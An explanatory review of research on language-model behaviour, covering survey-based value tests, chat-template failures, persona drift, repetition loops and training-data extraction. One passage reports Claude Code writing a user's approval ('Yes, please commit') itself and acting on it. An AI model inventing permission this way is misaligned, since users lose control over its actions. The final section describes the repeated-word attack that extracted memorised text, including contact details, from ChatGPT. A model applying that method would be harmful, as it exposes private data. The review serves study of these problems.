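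There is no reason to expect a model's answers about health insurance to match the average American's, so these answers are little evidence of whether a model has a character. They undermine a common way of deciding whom a model represents, which is to find the group whose answers its own most resemble. A model that answers almost at random will look most like whichever group has the most evenly divided answers. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best matched the opinions of Americans who were moderate, on low incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that these groups' answers were the closest to an even split within their categories.

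A further problem with political tests is that models often don't pick an answer. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave it to ten models at temperature 0. Without an instruction to choose, GPT-4 never picked an option, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for 75.8 per cent of the statements. In a sample of 100 replies with no option picked, 63 gave arguments for both sides.

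Röttger and colleagues then made GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B choose an answer, and worded the opening question in ten ways. Negative scores are left-wing on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing depending on the wording.

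When the same two models had to take a side in a blog post or opinion piece instead, GPT-3.5 reversed its usual answer on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. Because the reversals all went the same way, it is more likely that the multiple-choice form favours agreement, or that the essay form favours disagreement, than that the models changed their opinion on each issue.

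Röttger and colleagues didn't vary the order of the answers, but Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) did in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. In one test they reversed the answer scale, and in another they asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore place the same model near different countries by reversing the scale.

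Recent work compares the form directly with the trait that a test is supposed to measure. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave a Big Five personality test to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They assigned each model five different personas in turn. They also varied four things that shouldn't matter, in five ways each: the wording of the persona, the instruction, the wording of the item and the symbols for the options (such as 1–5, I–V or A–E). For each item they then calculated

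artifact share = (variation from the form) / (variation from the form + variation from the persona)

The share was above one half for many items, even in the largest models, although the persona generally had more effect in larger models. In most models, changing the instruction and the symbols affected the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. The personas may have included too little about personality to have a strong effect. The study also measured letter probabilities with reasoning switched off, so current assistants may do better.

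### Are the preferences coherent?

The best-known evidence for stable values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and told them to reply only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually sampling ten answers per prompt, and combined the results. Then they fitted a utility to each outcome:

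*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Here *μ* is how much the model favours an outcome, *σ* is how much that varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. The utilities predicted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle among three outcomes a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's ranking stayed much the same across seven languages, several wordings and different option labels, and when typing errors were added.

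Some order effects remained. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always pick A" as a learned way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it. Treating these cases as ties improved the fit to the model's other choices. But a fixed bias towards a letter would produce the same pattern without any strategy, because it would change the answer only when the preference was weak. Either way, the order effect in close cases doesn't cast doubt on the preferences in clear ones.

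In the most disputed result, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues compared the same countries in both directions. They also found that GPT-4o favoured some countries when it answered on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" for every pair.

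Both groups controlled for order, so order can't explain their disagreement. They disagree about what a forced choice measures. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked outright, and they regard the forced choices as more revealing. The neutral answer could be something the model learned to say in post-training, but a ranking that appears only when the model can't answer "equal" could equally be a set of tie-breaks. Models often give neutral answers when they can. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and did so between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

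One way to settle this is to check whether the rankings predict anything else. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models in the study by Mazeika and colleagues named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities that predicted more than 85 per cent of new choices in all 28 cases, then used a harder test. Models produced entries for a competition in which a sponsor would fund either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome if the entry won. The paper reports that the models' preferences failed to act as incentives. A forced-choice ranking can therefore predict other forced choices well without showing what a model will work for.

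Even the forced choices may not come from a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare every pair of 50 items, in both orders, with four wordings and random labels. In one task, gpt-oss-20b had to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The inconsistencies persisted within a single order and wording, so combining answers from different orders and wordings can't have caused them.

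Chawla and colleagues tested the choices against a rule that a single ranking should obey:

*p*ₓ𝓏 ≥ max(*p*ₓᵧ, *p*ᵧ𝓏)

Here *p*ₓᵧ is how often *x* beats *y*, and the rule applies when *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z* at least half the time. The rule relies on the noise being the same for every item. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary between outcomes, so their utilities can break the rule without any cycle. Cycles like gpt-oss-20b's are better evidence against a utility model, whether its noise is equal or varies.

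A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.57 for a pool of human answers and 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's number was 3.12 for judging jokes, so a model can have settled preferences on one subject but not on another.

### Order effects in people

The order of options also affects people's answers. People tend to favour the first options when they read a list and the last when they hear it, according to survey research that *GYROval* (2026) cites. Survey designers vary the order to deal with this, and the standard remedy for models is the same.

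Models' biases differ from people's in the details, however. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models favoured the letter "A" even when it wasn't the label of the first option. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested models for several known human habits, such as agreeing with whatever a question suggests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say its finding broadly matches their own, that models' biases are generally not human-like.

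A bored respondent might also prefer the first option, so that preference isn't necessarily an abstraction leak. A preference for a particular option letter, wherever it appears in the list, is harder to attribute to a character. Zheng and colleagues estimated this letter bias from about 5 per cent of the questions and used the estimate to correct the answers to the rest, without knowing which answers were right. The letter bias meets all three conditions for a leak.

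### When a claim about a trait survives

Consistent test results aren't enough to support a claim about a model's values. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven psychological tests, five times each in Chinese and English. The profiles were consistent enough to identify the model. But the item order and permitted responses stayed the same, so a bias caused by the test format could have been just as consistent. Further tests with other prompts showed that the profiles depended partly on context. The models also gave no valid answer to 13 per cent of items, most often on scales about extraversion, emotional stability or loyalty.

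Changing the form of the task is a better test, and some traits stay consistent when it changes. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier study that reworded an anxiety test and shuffled its answers, and found acceptable reliability in six of 12 models. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) told five open models to play various people and compared how they came across in questionnaires, essays, social media posts and chats. On a scale where 0 means fully consistent and 1 means random, scores for a happy or sad persona ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 across the models. Scores for a political stance ranged from 0.36 to 0.70, partly because questions about hobbies or television rarely bring out a person's politics.

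A claim that a model has a trait is justified if the trait remains when the answer order, labels and wording change, and if it is larger than the shifts those changes cause. The claim that GPT-3.5 scored as left-wing and libertarian on the Political Compass meets this standard, because the model stayed in that quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites evidence that models lean the same way on different political tests. Claims about GPT-3.5's exact coordinates do not meet the standard. GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country remains when the answer order changes but not when a neutral answer is added, so the finding applies only to forced choices.

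Röttger and colleagues recommend keeping claims narrow and testing models in the setting that matters. To check for political slant in essays, for example, a researcher would have the model write essays, wording the request in several ways.

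## When the Assistant stops answering and continues the text

Prompt format can also determine whether the Assistant answers. The markers in a chat template are the main sign that a text is a conversation, and without them the network may treat a request as part of some other document. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting. The model wrote a closing quotation mark and then the settings for a Python notebook, as though the request were a line stored in that file.

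The markers don't always prevent this. In another example from Marks and colleagues, a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, and the model replied with many lines of computer code. Programmers use that notation to show where a program should insert a user's message. Anthropic's format labels the speakers "Human" and "Assistant", so the same text could come from a real conversation or from a program that sets one up, and the network apparently continued the program.

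Post-training makes a helpful reply very probable after the marker that opens the Assistant's turn, but the user's message also affects the probabilities. If the message looks enough like the start of a document, the most probable continuation may be the rest of that document.

### Three dashes

On 27 July 2026, users of Claude Opus 5 began posting on X that some very short messages made it continue the text instead of answering. The next day a hobby blog, Austin’s Nerdy Things (2026), published *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, which reports 649 calls through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 through Anthropic's API.

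A message of three dashes often drew a story, an essay or a technical specification. One reply was a 10,601-character short story about a woman called Marisol. Two dashes drew a polite note that the message looked empty. One set of 72 calls compared different messages:

| Message | Average reply (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Two hash signs | 1,849 |
| Ten dashes | 1,399 |
| Three dashes | 1,326 |
| Three underscores | 666 |
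| Three equals signs | 464 |
| Three asterisks | 254 |
| Two dashes | 96 |
| One dash | 91 |
| "hi" | 34 |

These averages are rough, because each message got only about five calls and replies to the same message varied widely. Replies to ten identical messages of three dashes ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens.

The blogger thinks the trigger has to be valid Markdown, a notation for formatting text in which three dashes draw a line across the page and two hash signs start a heading. The results don't quite fit this explanation, because "1." had no effect even though it starts a list in Markdown, and three equals signs had an effect even though they mean nothing on their own. The effect may depend on how often a string opens or divides documents in the training text, but the blogger didn't test that.

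Some replies began in the middle of a word. The model might have been leaking part of the hidden template or continuing the user's text. To find out, the blogger sent three dashes followed by "layout: post", which is how the settings at the top of a web page file often begin. Replies started with "_id:", "_title:" or "_categories:", which turn the last word, "post", into "post_id", "post_title" and "post_categories". A leaked template would not depend on the user's last word, so the model must have been continuing the message.

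An unfinished word alone didn't make the Assistant continue the text. When the blogger sent "The quick brown fo", all 12 replies said that the message seemed to have been cut off. When a title was cut off in the same way inside page settings, the Assistant continued the text.

On Anthropic's interface with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), sending three dashes produced documents in 7 to 10 of 12 calls, depending on the settings. With one line describing the model as chatting with a user through a messaging interface, none of 24 calls produced a document. If the line had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 7 of 12 against 0 of 24 would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 times. The true rate with the line could still be as high as about 12 per cent.

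The line in the system prompt had to mention a conversation. With "You are a helpful assistant" and reasoning off, the model still wrote a document instead of answering in 9 of 12 calls, though it did so in only 1 of 12 with reasoning on. Reasoning didn't help without a system prompt, and the model wrote a document in 10 of 12 calls.

Other users produced the effect in Anthropic's own chat app with a different message, "see the below" followed by a long dash, although the blogger had concluded that ordinary chatbots were safe from it. In the forum thread *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, one reader got the effect about 70 per cent of the time, while another failed in more than 30 attempts with the app's memory switched off. In *What Claude Saw Below*, Nicholls (2026) describes several hundred such replies and reports finding the same fault in Opus 4.8. After 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger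 it reliably in Opus 5. Anthropic may have fixed it, but had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote.

Some users suspected that the model was leaking other people's conversations, because many replies read like messages to a chatbot. Nicholls thinks this very unlikely. The replies contained details from Nicholls's saved memories, such as the names of relatives and research projects, and even the invented users wrote with Claude's pet phrases, such as "load-bearing". The model was continuing text as a base model does, but those phrases suggest that it had not simply gone back to being one, because post-training had probably shaped its style.

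The blog's study has clear limits. Claude Opus 5 ran the tests and drafted the analysis of its own fault, some conditions had only four calls, and the blogger withdrew several claims, two of them after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the work. The basic effect is still credible because other people reproduced it and the blogger published every raw reply, but the explanation of which strings cause it is much less certain.

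The replies that begin mid-word are the best evidence of an abstraction leak. A helpful assistant would ask what three dashes meant, and a playful one might write a story, but neither would begin a reply with "_title:". That opening comes from the last few characters of the user's message, not from a change in the Assistant's mood. The effect of the system prompt is more ambiguous, because someone who didn't know that a person was waiting for a reply might also try to finish a scrap of text.

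### Replies that lost track of the speaker

In one run with reasoning switched off, the model's reply began with a tag that normally marks hidden reasoning. Within 1,488 characters it had drafted and approved a suitable two-sentence answer asking what the user wanted. It then wrote "Done." 27 times, "Final." 23 times and "Answer." 22 times. Eventually it wrote that it was stuck in a loop, then gave the answer it had drafted nearly 4,000 characters earlier.

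Loops have several general causes, but the template explains why writing "Done." didn't stop this one. The program stops only when the model produces the marker that ends a message, and "Done." is ordinary text. A person who had finished a short reply would send it.

In another run, the model wrote a message as a user who was learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother. The message broke off at "Am I". The model then wrote a reasoning tag, said the user's message had been cut off, guessed the rest of the question and gave sensible advice about the dough. Austin's Nerdy Things found visible markers of this kind in about 1 per cent of replies.

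The confusion could persist into the next turn. When Nicholls asked about a strange reply, the model's response firmly attributed it to Nicholls, and *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reports the same behavior. Read as a statement by the Assistant, this attribution is a false accusation, but it is consistent with the disputed text, which was worded like a user's message even though the template assigned it to the Assistant.

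Similar mistakes can matter more when a model acts on its own. In April 2026, Young reported on the forum LessWrong that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sometimes wrote a message labelled as coming from a human and then obeyed it. This happened with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 while the tool was monitoring training runs. A commenter described a case in which the tool asked whether to save some changes, wrote "Yes, please commit" itself and carried on until the user interrupted. A developer's blog post, *Claude mixes up*, describes Claude deciding that some typos were intentional, releasing the work and then insisting that the user had said so.

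The commenters on Young's post disagreed about the cause. One worried that a model might learn to invent permission so it could cut corners and still count as obedient, which would be a character explanation. Another blamed a failure of the markers that separate the speakers. Nobody tested either idea. If motive were the cause, invented permission should be most common where the model would benefit from it.

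### Writing the user's part

Normally the program stops the network at the end of the Assistant's turn. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open-weight models continue past this point by adding the marker that opens a user's turn. Someone who has just received an answer might thank the Assistant, object or ask a further question, but at temperature 0 the models rarely did any of these. The Qwen3.5 models mostly repeated the original question (78.5 per cent of the time), the gpt-oss models mostly restated the Assistant's answer (70.2 per cent), and GLM-4.7 most often planned a reply as though it were still the Assistant (43.0 per cent).

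Larger models were not reliably better at writing the user's next message. From the smallest Qwen3.5 model to the largest, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 41.6 to 96.8 per cent, but none of the eight models wrote a real follow-up to more than 1 per cent of those problems. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased Qwen3.5-27B's rate of real follow-ups from zero to 22 per cent, so plausible user messages must already have been among its less probable continuations.

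When Shekkizhar and colleagues also cut off the end of the Assistant's answer, GLM-4.7's rate of follow-ups on the maths problems rose from 1 to 55 per cent, with messages such as "Complete your answer." Qwen3.5-27B still wrote none. Another language model scored the results, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters.

The Assistant's preferences can also show when the model writes the user's turn. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads means working out the odds of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, which the model likes, and tails means a harmful task that it strongly dislikes. The message stops just before the result, leaving the model to continue in the user's voice. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent.

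Models are often biased when asked for a random choice, so a general preference for "heads" might explain a single result. To rule this out, Marks and colleagues paired each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked ones and tested every pair twice, swapping heads and tails, for 50 versions in total. Sonnet 4.5 still tended to choose the side that led to the liked task. Its base model usually stayed near 50 per cent, so the preference must have come from post-training.

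Here the Assistant's preferences affected the user's turn. Describing the user as an honest person with a fair coin predicts even odds, but the Assistant's preferences predict the output better. The reverse happened with Opus 5, when the network continued a document in the Assistant's turn instead of writing the Assistant's reply.

Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to write stories that go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into every character the network writes. The experiment can't distinguish between these. A simpler possibility is that post-training made the network less likely to lead any text towards harm. Comparing pairs of harmless tasks, one that the Assistant likes and one that it dislikes, would help test this.

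### Drifting into another character

A model can also stop sounding like the Assistant while still speaking as someone. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure this in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had it answer the same 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. They averaged the activations for each role and did the same for the model's normal replies. The axis is the difference:

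*v* = (average for the normal Assistant) − (average over the roles)

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations *h* onto this direction:

position = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖

A high value means the activations resemble those of the normal Assistant. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally answered with the name of the company that developed it, but after this push it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

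Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in how close a reply was to the Assistant, but little of the change from the previous reply. A practical request could bring the model back towards the Assistant.

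They could limit the drift by setting a minimum position *τ* in several layers. With *v* scaled to length one, the rule is

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

If the minimum is 5, the rule adds two units of *v* when the current position is 3 and changes nothing when it is already 7. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that assigned a harmful role, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The conversations used simulated users and none of the three models was at the frontier, so current assistants may drift less or differently.

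A character description can still cover this kind of drift. In one conversation, Qwen told an increasingly isolated user "I will be with you forever". This would be a surprising reply from a careful assistant but is natural for a devoted companion, and an observer who noticed the change could predict the next reply fairly well. However, the model's position on the axis doesn't identify the new character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often.

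Opus 5 replies to three dashes with a list of web page settings, which has no speaker whose beliefs or aims could explain it. An observer can still predict what comes next from the kind of document it is. Some of the other Opus 5 replies do have speakers, including prophets and poets. Llama and Gemma also turned to mystical, poetic prose when Lu and colleagues pushed them far from the Assistant. We don't know whether this prose and the Opus 5 replies have the same cause, because Lu and colleagues did not test Opus 5 and outsiders cannot access its activations.

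## Repetition loops and prompts to repeat a word

A language model can get stuck repeating one phrase, sometimes until it reaches its length limit. One Opus 5 reply, for example, kept writing "Done." In 2023, researchers found almost the opposite fault in ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat one word forever, it eventually stopped and wrote unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from its training data.

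### How a loop feeds itself

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens and counted how many ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. They compared several ways of choosing tokens, including beam search, which keeps multiple candidate continuations at each step and returns the one with the highest overall probability.

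| Method | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% |
| 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| All tokens, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| All tokens, temperature 1 | 0.22% |
| Text written by people | 0.28% |

In one example, beam search continued a news story about talking unicorns by writing the name of a Mexican university over and over. The search was working properly, because the model gave the loop a very high probability. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing regularly includes words a reader could not have guessed. A method that looks for the most probable text leaves those words out.

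In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition builds up by feeding a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence 100 times in a row and recording the probability of each token in each copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of the tokens. Further copies raised it more, until it levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, but the effect was stronger with sentences that were already probable, which is the kind greedy decoding produces.

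An invented example shows how temperature changes this feedback. Suppose a model has just finished a sentence and can either repeat it or move on. (A real model could leave the loop at any token, so this is a simplification.) After one copy, repeating has a lead of 0.5 logits over moving on. Each further copy adds 0.5, until the lead levels off at 2. With only two options, the softmax formula becomes

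*P*(repeat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−lead / *T*))

| Copies so far | Lead | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 81.8% | 99.8% |
| 4 or more | 2.0 | 88.1% | 99.97% |

The chance of ten more copies in a row is 15 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 86 per cent at 0.25. Once the lead has levelled off, the expected number of further copies is exp(2 / *T*), which is about 7 at *T* = 1 and about 3,000 at *T* = 0.25, and greedy decoding would never leave the loop.

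Researchers disagree about where the tendency to copy comes from. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two explanations. One is repetition in the training text. The other is parts of the trained network, such as induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Models also need those heads to learn from examples in a prompt, according to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), so removing them could weaken that ability. There may be no single cause, since *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found that several internal mechanisms can produce the same repetition.

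### Nucleus sampling

A higher temperature prevents most loops but makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. At any given point, tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary are each very unlikely, but their combined probability is high enough that a long text will include some of them. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary, GPT-2 generated a sentence about a migration of the "umidauda", an apparently invented animal.

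Their solution was nucleus sampling, also known as top-*p*. The program keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and samples only from that set. In the earlier example about Rwanda, at a temperature of 1 and with *p* = 0.9, the program keeps only "Burundi" and "The", which together have 96.4 per cent of the probability, so it never picks the wrong answer, "Tanzania". With *p* = 0.95, only 0.36 per cent of GPT-2's passages ended in a loop, close to the rate in human-written text.

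However, nucleus sampling can also make it impossible for a model to leave a loop that has already started. If one token has a probability of at least *p*, nucleus sampling excludes all the others. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call such a loop locked. In the invented example with *p* = 0.9, the low-temperature run locks after two copies, when the chance of repeating reaches 98.2 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the chance never reaches 90 per cent, so the model can still leave the loop. Chen and Wang fed 11 open models passages repeated up to 200 times. With *p* = 0.9, between 71 and 100 per cent of the passages were locked at the end, depending on the model, while none were locked without nucleus sampling.

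Preventing loops from locking does little good if the chance of escape remains tiny. Chen and Wang also had two small models write 360 tables, lists and other structured texts each. With the developers' recommended settings, 59 of Qwen3-4B's texts and 54 of Llama-3.1-8B's looped until they hit the length limit. When the program sampled from the whole vocabulary at a temperature of 0.6, no loop could lock, yet 53 and 40 texts still ran to the limit. At a temperature of 1, the numbers fell to 24 and 0, so the low temperature caused most of the looping. But at the higher temperature, Llama produced at least 90 per cent of the requested items in only 23.1 per cent of its texts, compared with 52.8 per cent at the recommended settings.

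### Repetition penalties

A program can also lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once, and a frequency penalty subtracts more for each earlier appearance. In the invented example, a presence penalty of 1 would still leave a 98.2 per cent chance of repeating at the low temperature. A frequency penalty of 0.5 per copy would reduce the lead to −2 after eight copies, and the chance of a ninth copy would be 0.03 per cent.

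But a lot of repetition is legitimate. Computer code, for example, has to reuse brackets and variable names. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a strong penalty (1.30, on a scale where 1.00 means none) broke one model's code. In 22 of 30 attempts at a program, the model ran to the maximum length while its syntax got steadily worse. A penalty of 1.15 didn't cause this problem, but it didn't reliably stop loops.

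*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) presents a more selective penalty, DRY, which applies only to a token that would extend a copied passage and grows with the length of the copy. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its measurement after every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Chen and Wang showed that these resets can let loops continue by inserting colons into passages that had locked into loops under nucleus sampling. With a colon every six tokens, 61 per cent of the passages stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2 per cent with a colon every eight tokens. When they used semicolons, which don't reset DRY, none stayed locked.

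DRY also lowered accuracy on two sets of maths problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because mathematical working reuses the same expressions. When a user asked for exact repetition, the success rate fell from above 90 per cent to about 10 per cent. To that user, the Assistant would seem unable or unwilling to follow a simple instruction, although the network would have repeated the text without the penalty. Chen and Wang propose penalising the number of copies instead of their length. This restored the maths scores and left only one of 1,800 structured texts looping to the limit, but recovered only about half of the lost ability to repeat on request.

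### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became less common as chat models improved, but they came back with reasoning models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine open reasoning models problems from an American school maths competition. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-gram, a sequence of 30 items, at least 20 times. At temperature 0, two families gave these results:

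| Family | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, and its teacher QwQ-32B | 30% | 10% | 4% |

In the second row, the two smaller models were trained on answers written by the largest, yet they looped far more often than it did. If they had learned perfectly, they would have looped about as often as the largest model, so Pipis and colleagues think errors in learning are a main cause. Most models also looped more on hard problems than on easy ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception, because they often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they were about to present it.

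Most of these loops disappeared at higher temperatures, and developers recommend temperatures with this in mind. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), DeepSeek advises 0.5 to 0.7 for R1 and the Qwen team advises 0.6 for Qwen3. In the paper's test at 0.2, 13 of 18 pieces of reasoning used up their whole token budget. The model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, never repeating itself exactly, so a test for exact repetition would miss these loops.

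In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found loops that persisted even at a temperature of 1. They wrote 700 tasks designed to cause loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes, and told each model to act as a meticulous person who never skips a step. The 12 open reasoning models looped on 15 to 62 per cent of the tasks. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.29 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.71 per cent. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, since the same open models looped on at most 10 per cent of a set of competition problems.

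Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Their figures for Qwen3 suggest why:

| Model | Repeated digits | Repeated statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.86% | 10.43% | 29.29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.99% | 5.43% | 27.41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.43% | 4.29% | 30.72% |

Larger models repeated statements less and digits more, so the total barely changed. Statement loops also fell with size in the Qwen models trained on R1's answers, from 44.86 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 36 per cent at 32 billion. The two studies may have measured different mixtures of loops.

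Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which errors in learning cause loops. In the first, an easy step wins because the useful step is hard to identify. Suppose a teacher's examples move forward with probability 0.7 and go back to the start with probability 0.3. If the student can't tell which of *n* steps is the right one, its best strategy in training is to split the 0.7 equally:

*P*(each forward step) = 0.7 / *n*

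Suppose a model gives going back a probability of 0.3 and splits the other 0.7 equally among five possible steps forward, so that each gets 0.14. Greedy decoding then goes back every time, even though the training examples usually moved forward. The researchers saw this happen in a small network they trained to find its way through a maze with five branches. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal only 5.48 per cent of the time, while picking a branch at random would give 20 per cent. A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop but doesn't teach it the right step. When the researchers trained a version on examples that also explored wrong branches and ran it at a temperature of 1, it did much better, but its routes were still 2.74 times as long as a perfect learner's.

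The second cause is a recurring mistake. When all five branches were equally good, the network still slightly favoured one or two of them, and it tended to favour the same ones on its next visit. Greedy decoding turned this bias into a loop. Accuracy was 44.43 per cent with greedy decoding and about 99 per cent at higher temperatures. The loops disappeared after training on examples that steered away from branches already tried.

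Mazes are much simpler than maths, but one real case looks like the first mechanism. While working on a problem about pairs of letters, the smallest OpenThinker3 model kept restating that the letters in each pair go in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues took its text up to the start of the final loop and had the small model and its teacher each continue from there five times. The small model looped every time, while the teacher never did.

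Duan and colleagues report that a model reaches an impasse just before it enters a loop of statements. It starts more and more sentences with "But" or "Wait" and restates the same ideas in new words before it repeats itself exactly. A detector that read the model's activations gave early warning of 64 to 76 per cent of these loops, but also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 per cent of normal runs.

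Developers can also train models not to loop. Xu and colleagues showed their model artificially repeated sentences and trained it to give each successive copy a lower probability. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a short training stage based on the models' own loops, which the developers applied to all six models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters.

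### ChatGPT and the repeated word

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied how much training text language models can reproduce. ChatGPT, then running on gpt-3.5-turbo, at first seemed to reproduce almost none. When the researchers gave it random snippets of web text to continue, 0.02 per cent of the tokens it wrote belonged to copied passages.

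When the model was asked to repeat a single word forever, it often wrote the word a few hundred times and then switched to other text. Most of that text was nonsense, but a small part was real text from the web, including passages from novels, computer code, whole poems and a person's email signature with contact details.

OpenAI hadn't published ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues checked for memorised text by combining four public collections of training text into a nine-terabyte dataset and searching it for ChatGPT's output. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. To choose that threshold, they looked for overlaps between the dataset and news articles written after the collections were made. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

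For $200 in fees, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They estimated that they could recover about a gigabyte with a bigger budget. Checking outputs against the dataset probably missed a lot of memorised text, since it identified only 70 of 494 outputs as containing any, while a manual web search found 150. Among the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9 per cent contained memorised details such as phone numbers or addresses.

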